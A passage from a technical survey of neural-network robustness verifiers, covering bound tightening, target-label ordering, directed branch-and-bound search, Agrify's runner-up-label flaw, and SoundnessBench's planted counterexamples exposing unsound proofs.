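| 3 × 100 | 14 | 35 (781 s) | 45 (7.4 s) | 45 (6.4 s) |
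| 6 × 100 | 19 | 31 (1,689 s) | 38 (6.7 s) | 39 (8.7 s) |
| 6 × 200 | 14 | 25 (6,178 s) | 29 (5.4 s) | 30 (1.0 s) |
| 9 × 200 | 25 | 36 (8,960 s) | 37 (3.2 s) | 40 (1.9 s) |

Kotha and colleagues report that DeepSRGR verified 31 images on the 6 × 200 network, which would put it ahead of both other tools, but Yang and colleagues' own figure is 25. The average runtimes for α,β-CROWN probably exclude images that timed out, because a single timeout would add six seconds to an average over 50 images.

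Assuming a violation helped DeepPoly far more than it helped α,β-CROWN. DeepPoly has no other way to recover from a loose relaxation, whereas α,β-CROWN can split units. Adding INVPROP to α,β-CROWN verified at most three more images per network. Running DeepSRGR for more rounds did not help much. Of the 15 images it had not verified on the 3 × 100 network within 5 rounds, it verified two with a limit of 20 rounds and no others with a limit of 50.

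INVPROP also helped on a much larger network, a cut-down object detector with 167,000 neurons. Its specification suits the method because a violation requires all of several output conditions to hold, rather than any one of them. α,β-CROWN could verify 348 of the 464 instances without tightening any hidden-unit bounds. Of the other 116, it verified 48 without INVPROP and 6 more with INVPROP applied to the last two hidden layers.

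### Clipping the box

INVPROP still has to optimise bounds for many hidden units. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that needs less computation and draws on information the verifier already has. Wherever the linear lower bound on the margin, a·x′ + c, is positive, the target label can't have the highest score, so the verifier needs to consider only inputs with a·x′ + c ≤ 0.

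A formula then shrinks the range of each pixel. If the pixel's coefficient is positive, its new upper limit is the value at which a·x′ + c reaches zero when all the other pixels minimize the function. A negative coefficient gives a new lower limit in the same way. In the worked example, this gives x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ −2/3, so z lies in [−1/3, 1], without solving a linear program. In larger problems, the smaller box can include many points that the inequality excludes, so a stronger version of the method applies the inequality directly to each hidden unit. With a single inequality, it finds the best multiplier exactly by sorting the values at which a coefficient changes sign.

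After shrinking the box, the box version avoids a full recalculation by putting the new pixel ranges into the linear formulas already stored for the hidden units. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while propagating all the bounds again can take 10 seconds. In the stronger version, the sorting method took 0.0028 seconds per round, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even with a limit of ten iterations. Zhou and colleagues report 96 per cent fewer subproblems in the best case. Their method is now part of α,β-CROWN.

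According to Zhou and colleagues, existing implementations usually compute the hidden-unit bounds once at the start and then optimise only the last layer. This loses precision, but it suits a classifier with many labels because the same bounds work for every label if they are computed without assuming a violation.

### Why the bounds do not transfer

Let V_j be the set of inputs in the box with m_j(x′) ≤ 0. Each refinement step for label j removes only points outside V_j, so the final bounds hold for every input in V_j, but they may not hold for other inputs. For example, if another label k scores highest at an input where j scores below the true label, that input is in V_k but not in V_j, and the bounds for j may exclude it.

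If the example with two inputs also has a label B with a score of 3x₁ + 1, the network is not robust, because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, B scores 4 and the true label scores 3.5. But the refinement for A left only the box with x₁ between −1 and 0 and x₂ between −1 and −2/3, where the true label scores at least 0.5 higher than B. A verifier that reused that box to check B would wrongly report B as safe.

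The mistake gets worse when the proof for A succeeds, because V_A is then empty and any bounds hold for its members, even contradictory ones such as z ≥ 1 and z ≤ 0. A verifier that kept those bounds could declare every other label safe without a valid proof.

Reuse is sound if V_k lies inside V_j. This happens, for example, when label k never scores higher than label j in the box, because k can then beat the true label only where j does too. But a complete verifier gains little from reuse in this case. If it has proved j safe, k is also safe, and if it has found a counterexample for j, the run ends. Reuse can help only if the verifier stopped working on j without reaching an answer.

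Several other results do carry over between labels. Bounds computed without assuming a particular label hold for every label, whatever slopes the verifier used. Within one half of a split, bounds that depend only on that split also hold for every label. Once the verifier has proved that label j is safe, it can add the constraint f_t > f_j to later problems.

### Recovering the repeated work

Wan and colleagues got the irregular timings with DeepZ and tentatively attributed them to lost reuse. On their network with five hidden layers, using target labels reduced the running time by 42 per cent at ε = 1, 7 per cent at ε = 3 and 15 per cent at ε = 5.

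Another of their results suggests that DeepZ repeated little work. On the network with two layers of 100 units at ε = 11, it proved no image robust, so most labels probably survived screening. If DeepZ had analysed the hidden layers again for each label, the guided version should have taken several times as long as the original. It took 45.8 seconds, plus 2.2 for sorting, and the original took 45.6. The modified tool may have kept its hidden-layer results or stopped at the first label it couldn't prove safe.

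A graphics processor can avoid repeated work by processing several labels in one batch, working backwards through the network for all of them at once. The labels share hidden-unit bounds and upper lines, and only the last-layer weights, slopes and multipliers differ. Each label still needs its own slopes, so 100,000 unstable units and 999 target labels would require almost 100 million slopes.

Sharing slopes reduces this number. Wang and colleagues share them between the hidden units of a layer when computing hidden-unit bounds, because separate slopes for each unit would be too many to optimise efficiently. Sharing slopes between target labels would be equally sound, but it can make both proofs fail, as it did for labels A and B in the one-input example. A reasonable compromise would be to share slopes at first, then use separate ones only for the labels that remain unproved.

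A verifier can also reuse results from branch and bound in later problems. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) records conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU cases that contain no violation. In a later problem, a solver for true-or-false formulas checks each new case against these conflicts and can discard the case or infer that other units must be on or off. The method is sound if both problems concern the same network and the old problem includes all of the new problem's inputs and violating outputs.

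Elsaleh and colleagues tested three tasks:

- They searched for the largest safe ε on 1,000 digit images. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of images solved rose from 160 to 185.
- They split the input box into smaller boxes to verify a spacecraft controller. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds over 491 problems.
- They looked for small sets of pixels that are enough to fix a network's decision. The average set shrank only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, although the search made progress faster after about 20 seconds.

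None of these tasks passes conflicts from one target label to another, and doing so would usually violate the soundness condition. The outputs where label A beats the true label do not generally include all those where label B does, so a combination of ReLU cases that is safe for A may contain a violation for B. A conflict is still reusable if it shows that no input in the box can produce a certain combination of cases, because that holds for every target label. A verifier would have to mark the conflicts it proved without using the margin, and pass on only those.

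The same distinction applies to cuts, which are extra linear constraints that remove part of a relaxation without removing any real input. A cut that follows from the network and the box alone holds for every label, but a cut that relies on an assumed violation holds only for that violation's label.

### Classifiers with 100 to 1,000 labels

A slow method becomes impractical if it has to run for every label. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with SDP-FO, a verifier based on semidefinite programming, which can give tighter bounds than linear programming but takes far longer. SDP-FO needed two to three hours on a graphics processor for one label. Wang and colleagues estimated that 200 images with ten labels would take 5,400 processor hours, and quoted the published results instead of running it. At three hours per label, 200 images with 1,000 labels would take about 600,000 hours.

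The projections below use Zhou and colleagues' timings to estimate how much longer hidden-unit bounds would take if their network had more outputs and the verifier updated the bounds once for each target label, one after another. For batches, the projections assume α,β-CROWN's default limit of 32 labels.

| Labels | Target labels | Batches | Full update, 10 s each | Clipping, 0.3 s each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
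| 10 | 9 | 1 | 1.5 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 100 | 99 | 4 | 17 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 200 | 199 | 7 | 33 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 999 | 32 | 2.8 hours | 5 minutes |

More labels don't necessarily make a benchmark harder. In the 2026 competition, the best result on TinyImageNet, which has 200 labels, was better than the best result on CIFAR-100. Results also depend on the networks, the perturbations and how many labels remain after the margin test.

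For a classifier with many labels, it therefore makes sense to compute one set of hidden-unit bounds without assuming any violation, use them to bound all the margins in batches, and refine the bounds only for the labels that are still unverified. If 5 of 999 target labels are left, full updates take 50 seconds in total, compared with 2.8 hours for all 999. With 500 left, they take almost an hour and a half, and a verifier may do better to split units under the shared bounds.

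## Directing the search within one label's problem

When bounds alone can't prove a target label safe, the verifier has to split that label's problem, sometimes into thousands of cases. It can also use the margin to choose which case to examine next, because when the lower bound on a case's margin is negative, the size of that bound roughly indicates how close the case comes to a violation. A search is property-directed if it uses the property being tested to decide its next step, such as how to move an attack, which case to examine or which unit to split.

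Property-directed reachability has a similar name but is a different technique, which engineers use to check hardware designs. They model a design as a transition system: a set of states, some initial states and a rule that gives the possible next states. The algorithm works backwards from forbidden states and records a constraint whenever it shows that the system cannot reach some state within a given number of steps. It ends by finding either a path from an initial state to a forbidden one, or a set of states that contains every initial state and no forbidden ones, and that the system can never leave. A feed-forward classifier computes its scores once, so it has no sequence of states for the algorithm to search.

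### One attack per target label

Several tools attack the network before any proof search, but an untargeted attack can miss an adversarial example that a targeted attack finds easily. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and the margins of its two wrong labels are

m_A = 1.5 − x and m_B = 1.5 + 2x.

Label A is safe, because its margin never falls below 0.5. Label B is reachable, because its margin is −0.5 at x = −1. An untargeted attack lowers whichever margin is smaller at the current point. A's margin is smaller to the right of 0, so an attack that starts there moves right and gets stuck at x = 1. Only an attack that starts to the left of 0 finds the adversarial example, so at least one of two random starts succeeds 75 per cent of the time. An attack targeting B moves left from every starting point and always succeeds.

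The example follows one from Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019). In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, they propose MultiTargeted, which runs PGD separately towards each wrong label. They prove that if the scores are linear in the pixels throughout the box, one run per wrong label finds the lowest margin of all. Each margin is then linear too, so an attack that keeps lowering it cannot get stuck before the minimum. An attack that lowers whichever margin is smallest at the current point can still get stuck, as at x = 1.

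Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers with three labels and gave the untargeted attack two starts on each. It succeeded on 96.16 per cent of the inputs that had an adversarial example. The attack always succeeded when both wrong labels were reachable, but 92.39 per cent of the time when only one was. Targeted attacks therefore help most when few labels are reachable, which is also when the order of labels matters most.

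Real networks are not linear, so the guarantee does not apply to them. The table gives the percentage of test images that each of three robustly trained networks still classified correctly under attack. A lower percentage means a stronger attack, and both methods computed the same number of gradients. TRADES is a robust training method.

| Network | ε | Untargeted | One attack per label | All attacks together |
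|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 88.21 | 88.43 | 88.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 44.51 | 44.05 | 44.03 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 53.70 | 53.07 | 53.05 |

On CIFAR-10, the targeted attacks broke about 46 and 63 more images per 10,000, but on MNIST they broke 22 fewer. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network is far from linear near the test images, so extra starting points helped more than extra targets. The choice of attack can also change whether one network looks more robust than another. On ImageNet, a network with added noise-removing blocks looked more robust than the standard version under the untargeted attack, but the two were about equal under targeted attacks.

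It makes sense for a verifier to run both kinds of attack, because together they give slightly better results than either alone. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) supports mixing objectives in general. In its tests, PGD runs that combined cross-entropy, a standard training loss, with a margin-based objective were always stronger than runs that used only one.

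### How ABONN and Oliva score a case

If the attacks fail, the verifier begins to split the problem into cases. A basic branch-and-bound verifier opens cases in the order it created them, which is breadth-first search. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ABONN, which uses a score to open the most suspicious cases first. Oliva, from largely the same group, uses the same score with different search rules.

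When the verifier bounds a case, it also obtains a candidate input, the point where the relaxed problem looks worst. It runs the network on this input. If the network misclassifies it, the run ends with a real counterexample. Otherwise the case stays open, and its score is

λ·d/K + (1 − λ)·b/b_min,

where d is the number of splits that led to the case, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, b is the case's negative lower bound and b_min is the lowest such bound. Both tools set λ to 0.5 by default. A proved case scores minus infinity, so the search never returns to it.

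The first term favours cases that the verifier has split more often. Each split removes some relaxation error, so a case that still has a negative bound after many splits is more likely to contain a real violation. The second term favours cases whose bounds are furthest below zero.

In practice the first term has little influence. With λ at 0.5, ten splits add about 0.01 to the score on a network with 512 ReLUs and less than 0.001 on one with 6,756, while the second term can add up to 0.5. The search order therefore depends almost entirely on the bound, which has the same weakness as label affinity, because a very low bound may reflect a loose relaxation instead of a nearby violation. Splitting usually raises the bound, so this score also tends to return the search to cases it has hardly split.

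Both tools start each round at the root of the tree, which represents the whole problem, and walk down to an open case. Every split case takes the higher of its two halves' scores. The tools differ in how they choose a half at each step:

- Greedy Oliva always takes the half with the higher score, so it ends at the highest-scoring open case in the tree.
- ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which adds a bonus for halves that it has explored less.
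- Annealed Oliva sometimes chooses at random, and does so less and less often as the search goes on.

ABONN's bonus is c·√(2 ln N / n), where N is the number of cases generated so far in the subtree rooted at the current case, n is the same count for the half being scored, and c is 0.2. Suppose N is 21 and the halves have counts of 15 and 5, with scores of 0.45 and 0.40. The bonuses are 0.13 and 0.22, so the totals are 0.58 and 0.62, and ABONN chooses the second half despite its lower score. Unlike many versions of Monte Carlo tree search, ABONN makes no random choices.

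Annealed Oliva chooses between the two halves using a rule from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts bad moves often at first and rarely later. If the halves' scores differ by Δ, it picks one at random with probability e^(−Δ/T) and otherwise takes the higher-scoring one. The temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 1 per cent each round. When the scores differ by 0.1, the chance of picking the lower-scoring half is 45 per cent at the start, 24 per cent after 200 rounds and practically zero after 500.

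### A small tree in two orders

Fukuda and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a small network that violates its property. The bound for the whole problem is −2.7 and the candidate input is not a real counterexample, so the verifier splits a ReLU. The two halves have bounds of −2.52 and −2.65, and neither half's candidate is a real counterexample. Splitting the half with the bound of −2.65 again gives two parts, one of which contains a counterexample.

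| Visit | Breadth-first | Directed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole problem (−2.7) | Whole problem (−2.7) |
| 2 | First half (−2.52) | First half (−2.52) |
| 3 | Second half (−2.65) | Second half (−2.65) |
| 4 and 5 | Both parts of the first half | Both parts of the second half, one with the counterexample |
| 6 and 7 | Both parts of the second half, one with the counterexample | – |

The directed order saves two of the seven visits because −2.65 is lower than −2.52. With the default settings, the scores of the two halves differ by only 0.024, so they guide the search only weakly. Annealed Oliva would choose the wrong half first 49 per cent of the time. If the counterexample had been in the first half, breadth-first search would have needed five visits and the directed order seven.

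### Tests on 552 and 690 problems

Both papers used two fully connected MNIST networks and three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The breadth-first baseline used the same bounds and the same rule for choosing which unit to split, so the comparison isolates the effect of search order fairly well. The table shows how many problems each method solved, by proof or by counterexample. The Oliva results come from *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*.

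| Network | ABONN test: problems | Breadth-first | ABONN | Oliva test: problems | Breadth-first | Greedy Oliva | Annealed Oliva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 112 | 95 | 92 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 104 | 59 | 57 | 78 | 65 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 115 | 27 | 106 | 173 | 42 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 120 | 23 | 67 | 143 | 33 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 101 | 26 | 75 | 196 | 40 | 131 | 112 |
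| Total | 552 | 230 | 397 | 690 | 276 | 539 | 510 |

Nearly all the gains come from CIFAR-10. On the two MNIST networks together, ABONN solved five fewer problems than breadth-first search, and greedy Oliva solved one more. Annealed Oliva solved three more on the two-layer network but 12 fewer on the four-layer one.

The largest speed-ups for Oliva were about 25-fold on MNIST and 80-fold on CIFAR-10, but typical gains were much smaller. Greedy Oliva's median speed-up was 2.2 over all problems, 1.04 and 1.10 on the two MNIST networks, and 6.9, 2.8 and 3.0 on the base, deep and wide CIFAR-10 networks. The largest ratios occur where the baseline reached the time limit, so the true ratios there may be higher. On one MNIST problem, greedy Oliva was about 50 times slower than the baseline. The maximum for ABONN is less clear, because the figure in the abstract is 24.7 for CIFAR-10, while the speed-ups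 in the discussion of results are around 20 to 80.

Randomness added little to Oliva's search. The annealed version solved 11 problems that the greedy version did not, but failed to solve 40 that the greedy version did. In a separate comparison on 34 violated problems, annealed Oliva did better than ABONN, which often found no counterexample on the harder ones. But Oliva was run several times with different random choices, which gave it more total time. ABONN was given extra time on one problem and still failed.

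α,β-CROWN solved 249 of the 552 problems and 307 of the 690, fewer than any of the directed tools. This says little about the order of cases, because α,β-CROWN uses different bounds and a different splitting rule. It is also designed for graphics processors, and both papers list only an eight-core machine with 16 GB of memory.

### Violated and proved problems

Directed search helps mainly when a counterexample exists. Among violated problems that both Oliva and the baseline solved, greedy Oliva had a median speed-up of about 2.5 times on the base CIFAR-10 network. On proved problems, Oliva and the baseline took about the same time. ABONN showed the same pattern on the two-layer MNIST network.

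Greedy Oliva solved 271 problems that the baseline did not. Most of these probably have counterexamples, since the two tools would have taken about equally long to complete a proof. A strong attack might have settled many of them without branch and bound. NeuralSAT, another verifier in the Oliva tests, ran an attack first, and greedy Oliva still solved 226 problems that NeuralSAT did not. This suggests that directed search finds some counterexamples that attacks miss. But the paper describes NeuralSAT's attack only as random, and neither paper includes a test of one targeted PGD attack per label followed by breadth-first search.

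The choice of problems may also have favoured directed search. For each image, the Oliva experiments started at ε = 8/255 and kept the first value at which the baseline had to split. They did not filter out images that an attack could break, and violated problems stayed in the test unless the baseline found a counterexample immediately. As with the order of labels, running an attack first would remove many of the problems on which order matters, so the average gain in practice is probably smaller.

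### Why a proof gains little from case order

A proof has to close every case. If the rule for choosing the next unit to split depends only on the current case, the verifier makes the same splits whatever order it takes the cases in, so the finished tree and the number of bounds to compute are the same.

Fukuda and colleagues nevertheless found that ABONN was faster on proved problems for the deep CIFAR-10 network, and suggested that its search led to better choices of unit. This is hard to explain from their description, because their rule picks a unit using only the current case. The order in which ABONN visits cases could change the tree if the implementation carried information from one case to another, but the paper gives no evidence that it does.

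Choosing a better unit to split can make a proof much shorter. Suppose splitting one particular ReLU lets the verifier prove both halves at once. If the verifier splits that unit first, it bounds three cases: the whole problem and the two halves. If it first splits k units that don't help, it has to split the useful unit in each of the resulting 2ᵏ cases, and bounds 2ᵏ⁺² − 1 cases in total. With ten unhelpful splits, the number rises from 3 to 4,095, and the verifier has to bound all of them regardless of the order in which it visits them.

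Rules for choosing which unit to split, such as BaBSR, FSB and DeepSplit, estimate which split will improve the bound most. ABONN and Oliva use DeepSplit and change only the order in which they explore cases, so either could work with a better splitting rule.

### Choosing the unit for one label

The best unit to split depends on the target label. Suppose two last-layer units, h₁ and h₂, both have inputs between −1 and 1. Label A's margin contains −2h₁ − 0.1h₂, and label B's contains −0.1h₁ − 2h₂. The upper line of the relaxation overshoots each ReLU by at most 0.5, so the possible errors are:

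| Unit | Error in A's margin | Error in B's margin |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | up to 1 | up to 0.05 |
| h₂ | up to 0.05 | up to 1 |

If the bound for A is −0.4, splitting h₁ may be enough to prove A safe. Splitting h₂ alone cannot be enough if the other bounds stay the same, because it removes an error of at most 0.05. For B, splitting h₂ is the better choice.

Neither ABONN nor Oliva separates the labels. Oliva checks whether the smallest margin over all wrong labels is positive, and ABONN checks whether the label stays the same. A case therefore stays open until the verifier has ruled out every wrong label for it, and its score does not show which label keeps it open. The Oliva paper cites Guo and colleagues' work on ordering labels as related, but does not combine it with Oliva.

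Proving each label separately can take far fewer cases than a joint proof, or somewhat more. Suppose each of nine wrong labels needs one split, each on a different unit. Nine separate proofs take three cases each, or 27 in total. A joint proof has to split all nine units along every path, which takes 1,023 cases. If all nine labels need the same unit instead, the joint proof takes only three cases, and the separate proofs still take 27. Real problems fall between these extremes because the labels share hidden layers but have different last-layer weights.

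Both search methods work unchanged for a fixed label j. The verifier can replace the smallest margin with m_j, so that the bound in the score refers to label j alone. It could also keep the open cases of all labels in one queue and always take the highest-scoring pair of label and case, though neither paper tests this. The verifier would then choose the label and the case together, but scores for different labels would need a common scale.

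### Choosing splits for changes to a few pixels

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how to choose each split. It verifies networks against a different kind of perturbation, in which an adversary may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. With five pixels in a 28-by-28 image, the verifier must cover about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of pixels.

FocusBranch groups these sets into cases. Each case has a set S of pixels and a number l, and covers the changes in which at least l of the altered pixels lie in S, assuming that the adversary uses the full allowance. If the bounds can't prove a case safe, the verifier can replace S with smaller sets, chosen so that every group of l pixels from S lies within at least one of them. Once S has exactly l pixels, the verifier can instead create a new case for each possible position of one more altered pixel.

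Before verification, Deng and colleagues attack the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks and set aside images with known adversarial examples. Most of the remaining work is therefore proving robustness, and the order of cases matters little for that. The tool takes cases from a simple queue and uses its planning time to choose the splits. It samples cases of different sizes, measures how often the bounds prove them safe and how long this takes, and chooses the plan with the lowest predicted total time.

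A plan with larger sets has fewer cases, but more of them fail and need another split. Suppose one plan starts with 100 large cases that take 1 second each, and 10 of them fail and need 50 more seconds each. This plan takes 600 seconds. A plan with 1,000 small cases that take 0.5 seconds each and never fail takes 500 seconds, so it is faster. If only 5 of the large cases failed, the first plan would take 350 seconds and be faster than the second.

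With five altered pixels, FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 images, compared with 375 for the best earlier tool. Part of this gain comes from processing cases in batches, which the earlier tool does not do. In a test on one network, which gives cleaner evidence about splitting, the full method verified 61 of 70 images, while versions restricted to one kind of split verified 49 and 56. Deng and colleagues require every wrong label's margin to be positive before they close a case, so their plans cover all nine wrong labels at once. Sampling separately for each label could show that some labels need much smaller sets than others, but planning would take longer.

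## What guidance can miss

Checking target labels in a poor order only wastes time, but a verifier can wrongly report that a fragile network is robust if it skips a label, rules one out using an incorrect bound, or fails to record that one is unresolved. Anyone who relies on a guided proof therefore needs to know the outcome for every incorrect label.

### The safety argument

A "robust" answer from a guided verifier depends on four premises:

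- The list of target labels starts with every wrong label.
- The verifier dismisses a label without a search only if a sound bound shows that its margin is positive throughout the box.
- The back end proves every remaining label safe throughout the box.
- If the back end leaves any label undecided, the overall answer is "unknown".

If the list is complete and every label on it has a valid dismissal or proof, all the margins are positive at every input in the box, which is equivalent to robustness. The rule about "unknown" keeps the program from reporting robustness too early.

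Wan and colleagues argue that their procedure is sound if the back end is sound, because the back end has returned "true" for every label on the sorted list. But that list omits the labels that screening dismissed, so the conclusion also depends on the screening code.

The results show no sign of wrong dismissals during screening. Such errors can only raise the number of images reported as robust, and the counts with and without guidance were the same in all ten runs that MIPVerify finished.

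### Agrify and the runner-up label

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, use an attack to simplify a mixed-integer program. Their tool, Agrify, comes from the same group as the 2020 paper and works in four steps:

1. Run PGD and measure the distance ε̂ between the image and the adversarial example it finds.
2. Compute bounds for the hidden units over the box of radius ε̂.
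3. Use these bounds to build a mixed-integer program that looks for the closest adversarial example within ε.
4. Return "robust" if the program has no solution, and the adversarial example otherwise.

By default, Zhu and colleagues' program targets only the runner-up label. If the program has no solution, the runner-up is ruled out, but the other eight wrong labels of a digit classifier may not be.

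Suppose an adversary can change a single number d from 0 to any value between −1 and 1. The true label always scores 5, the runner-up scores 4 + 0.5d, and a third label scores 1 + 5d.

| d | True label | Runner-up | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 3.5 | −4 |
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 6 |

The runner-up never scores more than 4.5, so the program has no solution and the answer is "robust". But the third label wins whenever d is above 0.8. It starts 3 points behind the runner-up, but its score rises ten times as fast. Loose bounds didn't cause the mistake, since all the scores are linear.

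PGD would probably find this violation in the first step, because raising d helps both wrong labels. Suppose it stops at d = 0.9. According to the published algorithm, Agrify then sets ε̂ to 0.9, computes its bounds and finds that the runner-up can't win. It returns "robust", even though it has already computed an adversarial example. Zhu and colleagues explain that they use only the distance from PGD's example, not the example itself.

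Using bounds from the smaller box can also make the program miss an adversarial example if it covers only the runner-up label. PGD's example may belong to a different label, so the runner-up's own closest example may lie between ε̂ and ε, where the bounds no longer hold. If the program covers every wrong label, the bounds are safe, because the closest adversarial example can't be further away than the one PGD found.

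Neither problem affected the published counts. Zhu and colleagues tested six networks on the first 100 images of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), allowing each pixel to change by up to 15 grey levels. Agrify and MIPVerify gave the same numbers of robust and non-robust images for every network.

| Network | Images tested | Not robust | Robust | Agrify (s) | MIPVerify (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
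| MNIST, 48 ReLUs | 99 | 96 | 3 | 203 | 1,452 |
| MNIST, 60 ReLUs | 99 | 87 | 12 | 566 | 2,262 |
| MNIST, 1,024 ReLUs | 99 | 83 | 15 | 24,731 | 69,054 |
| MNIST, 500 ReLUs, robustly trained | 98 | 4 | 94 | 1,028 | 36,495 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 48 ReLUs | 87 | 85 | 2 | 351 | 1,548 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 60 ReLUs | 87 | 86 | 0 | 1,042 | 3,303 |

Both tools left one image undecided on the network with 1,024 ReLUs, so their counts in the last row are one short of the total. Leaving out a label can only change a verdict from "not robust" to "robust", so the matching counts suggest that Agrify didn't misjudge any of these images.

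But the test was easy to pass. Of the 441 non-robust images, 437 come from the five networks without robust training, which were robust on only 32 of 471 images. When networks are this easy to fool, an adversary can usually reach several wrong labels, and the runner-up is likely to be one of them. Zhu and colleagues print one adversarial example per digit for each tool, and for five of the ten digits, Neurify's example has a different wrong label from Agrify's. A smaller ε, at which many images have only one reachable wrong label, would have made a better test.

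Zhu and colleagues don't say whether these runs used the default target. If so, some of the 2.8- to 36-fold speed-up came from checking one label instead of nine.

Other evidence suggests that checking only the most likely label would miss violations. At ε = 3 on the network with five hidden layers, Guo and colleagues found adversarial examples more often for the fourth-ranked label than for the first. So on at least one image, they found an adversarial example for the fourth label but none for the first, though their incomplete verifier may have missed some.

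Agrify's problem is easy to fix. If PGD's example lies within ε, the tool can return it immediately. Otherwise it can screen all the wrong labels and solve a program for each one that remains. In the example with d, the interval test would rule out the runner-up, whose upper bound is 4.5, and keep the third label, whose upper bound is 6. If a user wants to check only one label, the tool should name that label in its answer, as in "robust against label 3".

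A partial list of target labels is fine for an attack, because a failed attack doesn't prove robustness anyway. On a classifier with 200 labels, for example, an attack might target the nine most likely wrong labels and never try the other 190. A benchmark may also name one target label per problem, as in the CIFAR-10 tests of β-CROWN, as long as nobody counts the results as full robustness proofs. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by requiring robustness specifications to include all the other classes.

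### Wrong bounds and planted counterexamples

The back end doesn't check labels that screening has dismissed, so even an exact back end can't correct a mistake in the bounds. For a dismissal to be sound, the computed score ranges must contain every score that the network can produce in the box. Sampling doesn't guarantee this. In the example with d, if the samples were at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the third label's highest sampled score would be 3.5, and the label would look safe.

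SobolBox, an entry in the 2026 competition, runs this risk. It samples inputs, uses two optimisation methods to look for the most extreme outputs, and reports a proof if the range it has found contains no violation. The optimisers would easily find d = 1 in the example, but on a real network they can get stuck before reaching the most extreme outputs. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls these proofs "high-confidence but unsound".

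Programming errors are harder to spot, because a false proof looks like a real one unless somebody knows a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built networks with planted counterexamples. They used random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers. For half of these inputs, they chose a point near a corner of the box around the input. They trained each network to mislabel the chosen points by a small margin while resisting PGD attacks everywhere else.

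After training, a planted counterexample was kept only if strong attacks found no violation in its box. The attacks were PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. Because each of their boxes contains a known counterexample, any claim to have proved one of the boxes robust is false.

Three of the four verifiers they tested made such claims. The table gives the number of false proofs on the affected networks, calculated from the published percentages. For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the first number is for splitting units and the second is for splitting the input box.

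| Network | Planted counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou (2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9, 6 | 9, 3 | 0 |
| Tanh activation, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10 |

The 2024 version of Marabou and the fourth verifier, PyRAT, gave no false proofs, but neither could run on the transformers.

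The errors with average pooling came from the bound computation, which screening also depends on. An average-pooling layer slides a window over the image and outputs the mean of the values inside it at each position. The library auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. If a window three pixels wide moved one pixel at a time, the bounds were for a different network, and the library gave no warning. Its developers have since corrected this.

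α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use auto_LiRPA, so they made the same mistake on the same networks. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence that a result is correct if they share the code that computes the bounds. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

Competitions have trouble detecting false proofs for the same reason. Marabou reported a proof for every problem in the 2023 vision-transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers discovered only later that the proofs were unsound. ACT's perfect score on the 2026 transformer benchmark looks similar, and its developers list eager falsification among the ideas behind its search. There is no evidence that eager falsification caused the score, but faulty screening would produce the same pattern.

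The scoring discourages false proofs only if somebody is likely to expose them. In 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150 and "unknown" earned nothing. If a tool can't settle a problem, claiming a proof raises its expected score whenever the chance of exposure is below 1 in 16.

Planted counterexamples raise that chance, and the competition has used SoundnessBench, which contains them, since 2025. Kaulen and colleagues announced that every SoundnessBench instance that year had a counterexample. A developer who knows this can switch off "robust" answers for the whole benchmark. SoundnessBench's original design avoids this by mixing in an equal number of ordinary inputs.

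SoundnessBench can't show whether a tool handles its list of labels correctly, because the benchmark's networks have only two labels. The one wrong label is always the runner-up, so Agrify's default would cover the whole list. But the training method isn't limited to two labels, because it picks the planted example's wrong label at random. A version with ten labels could plant counterexamples for labels that score low on the clean input, which would reveal a tool that drops those labels.

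### Checking the dismissals

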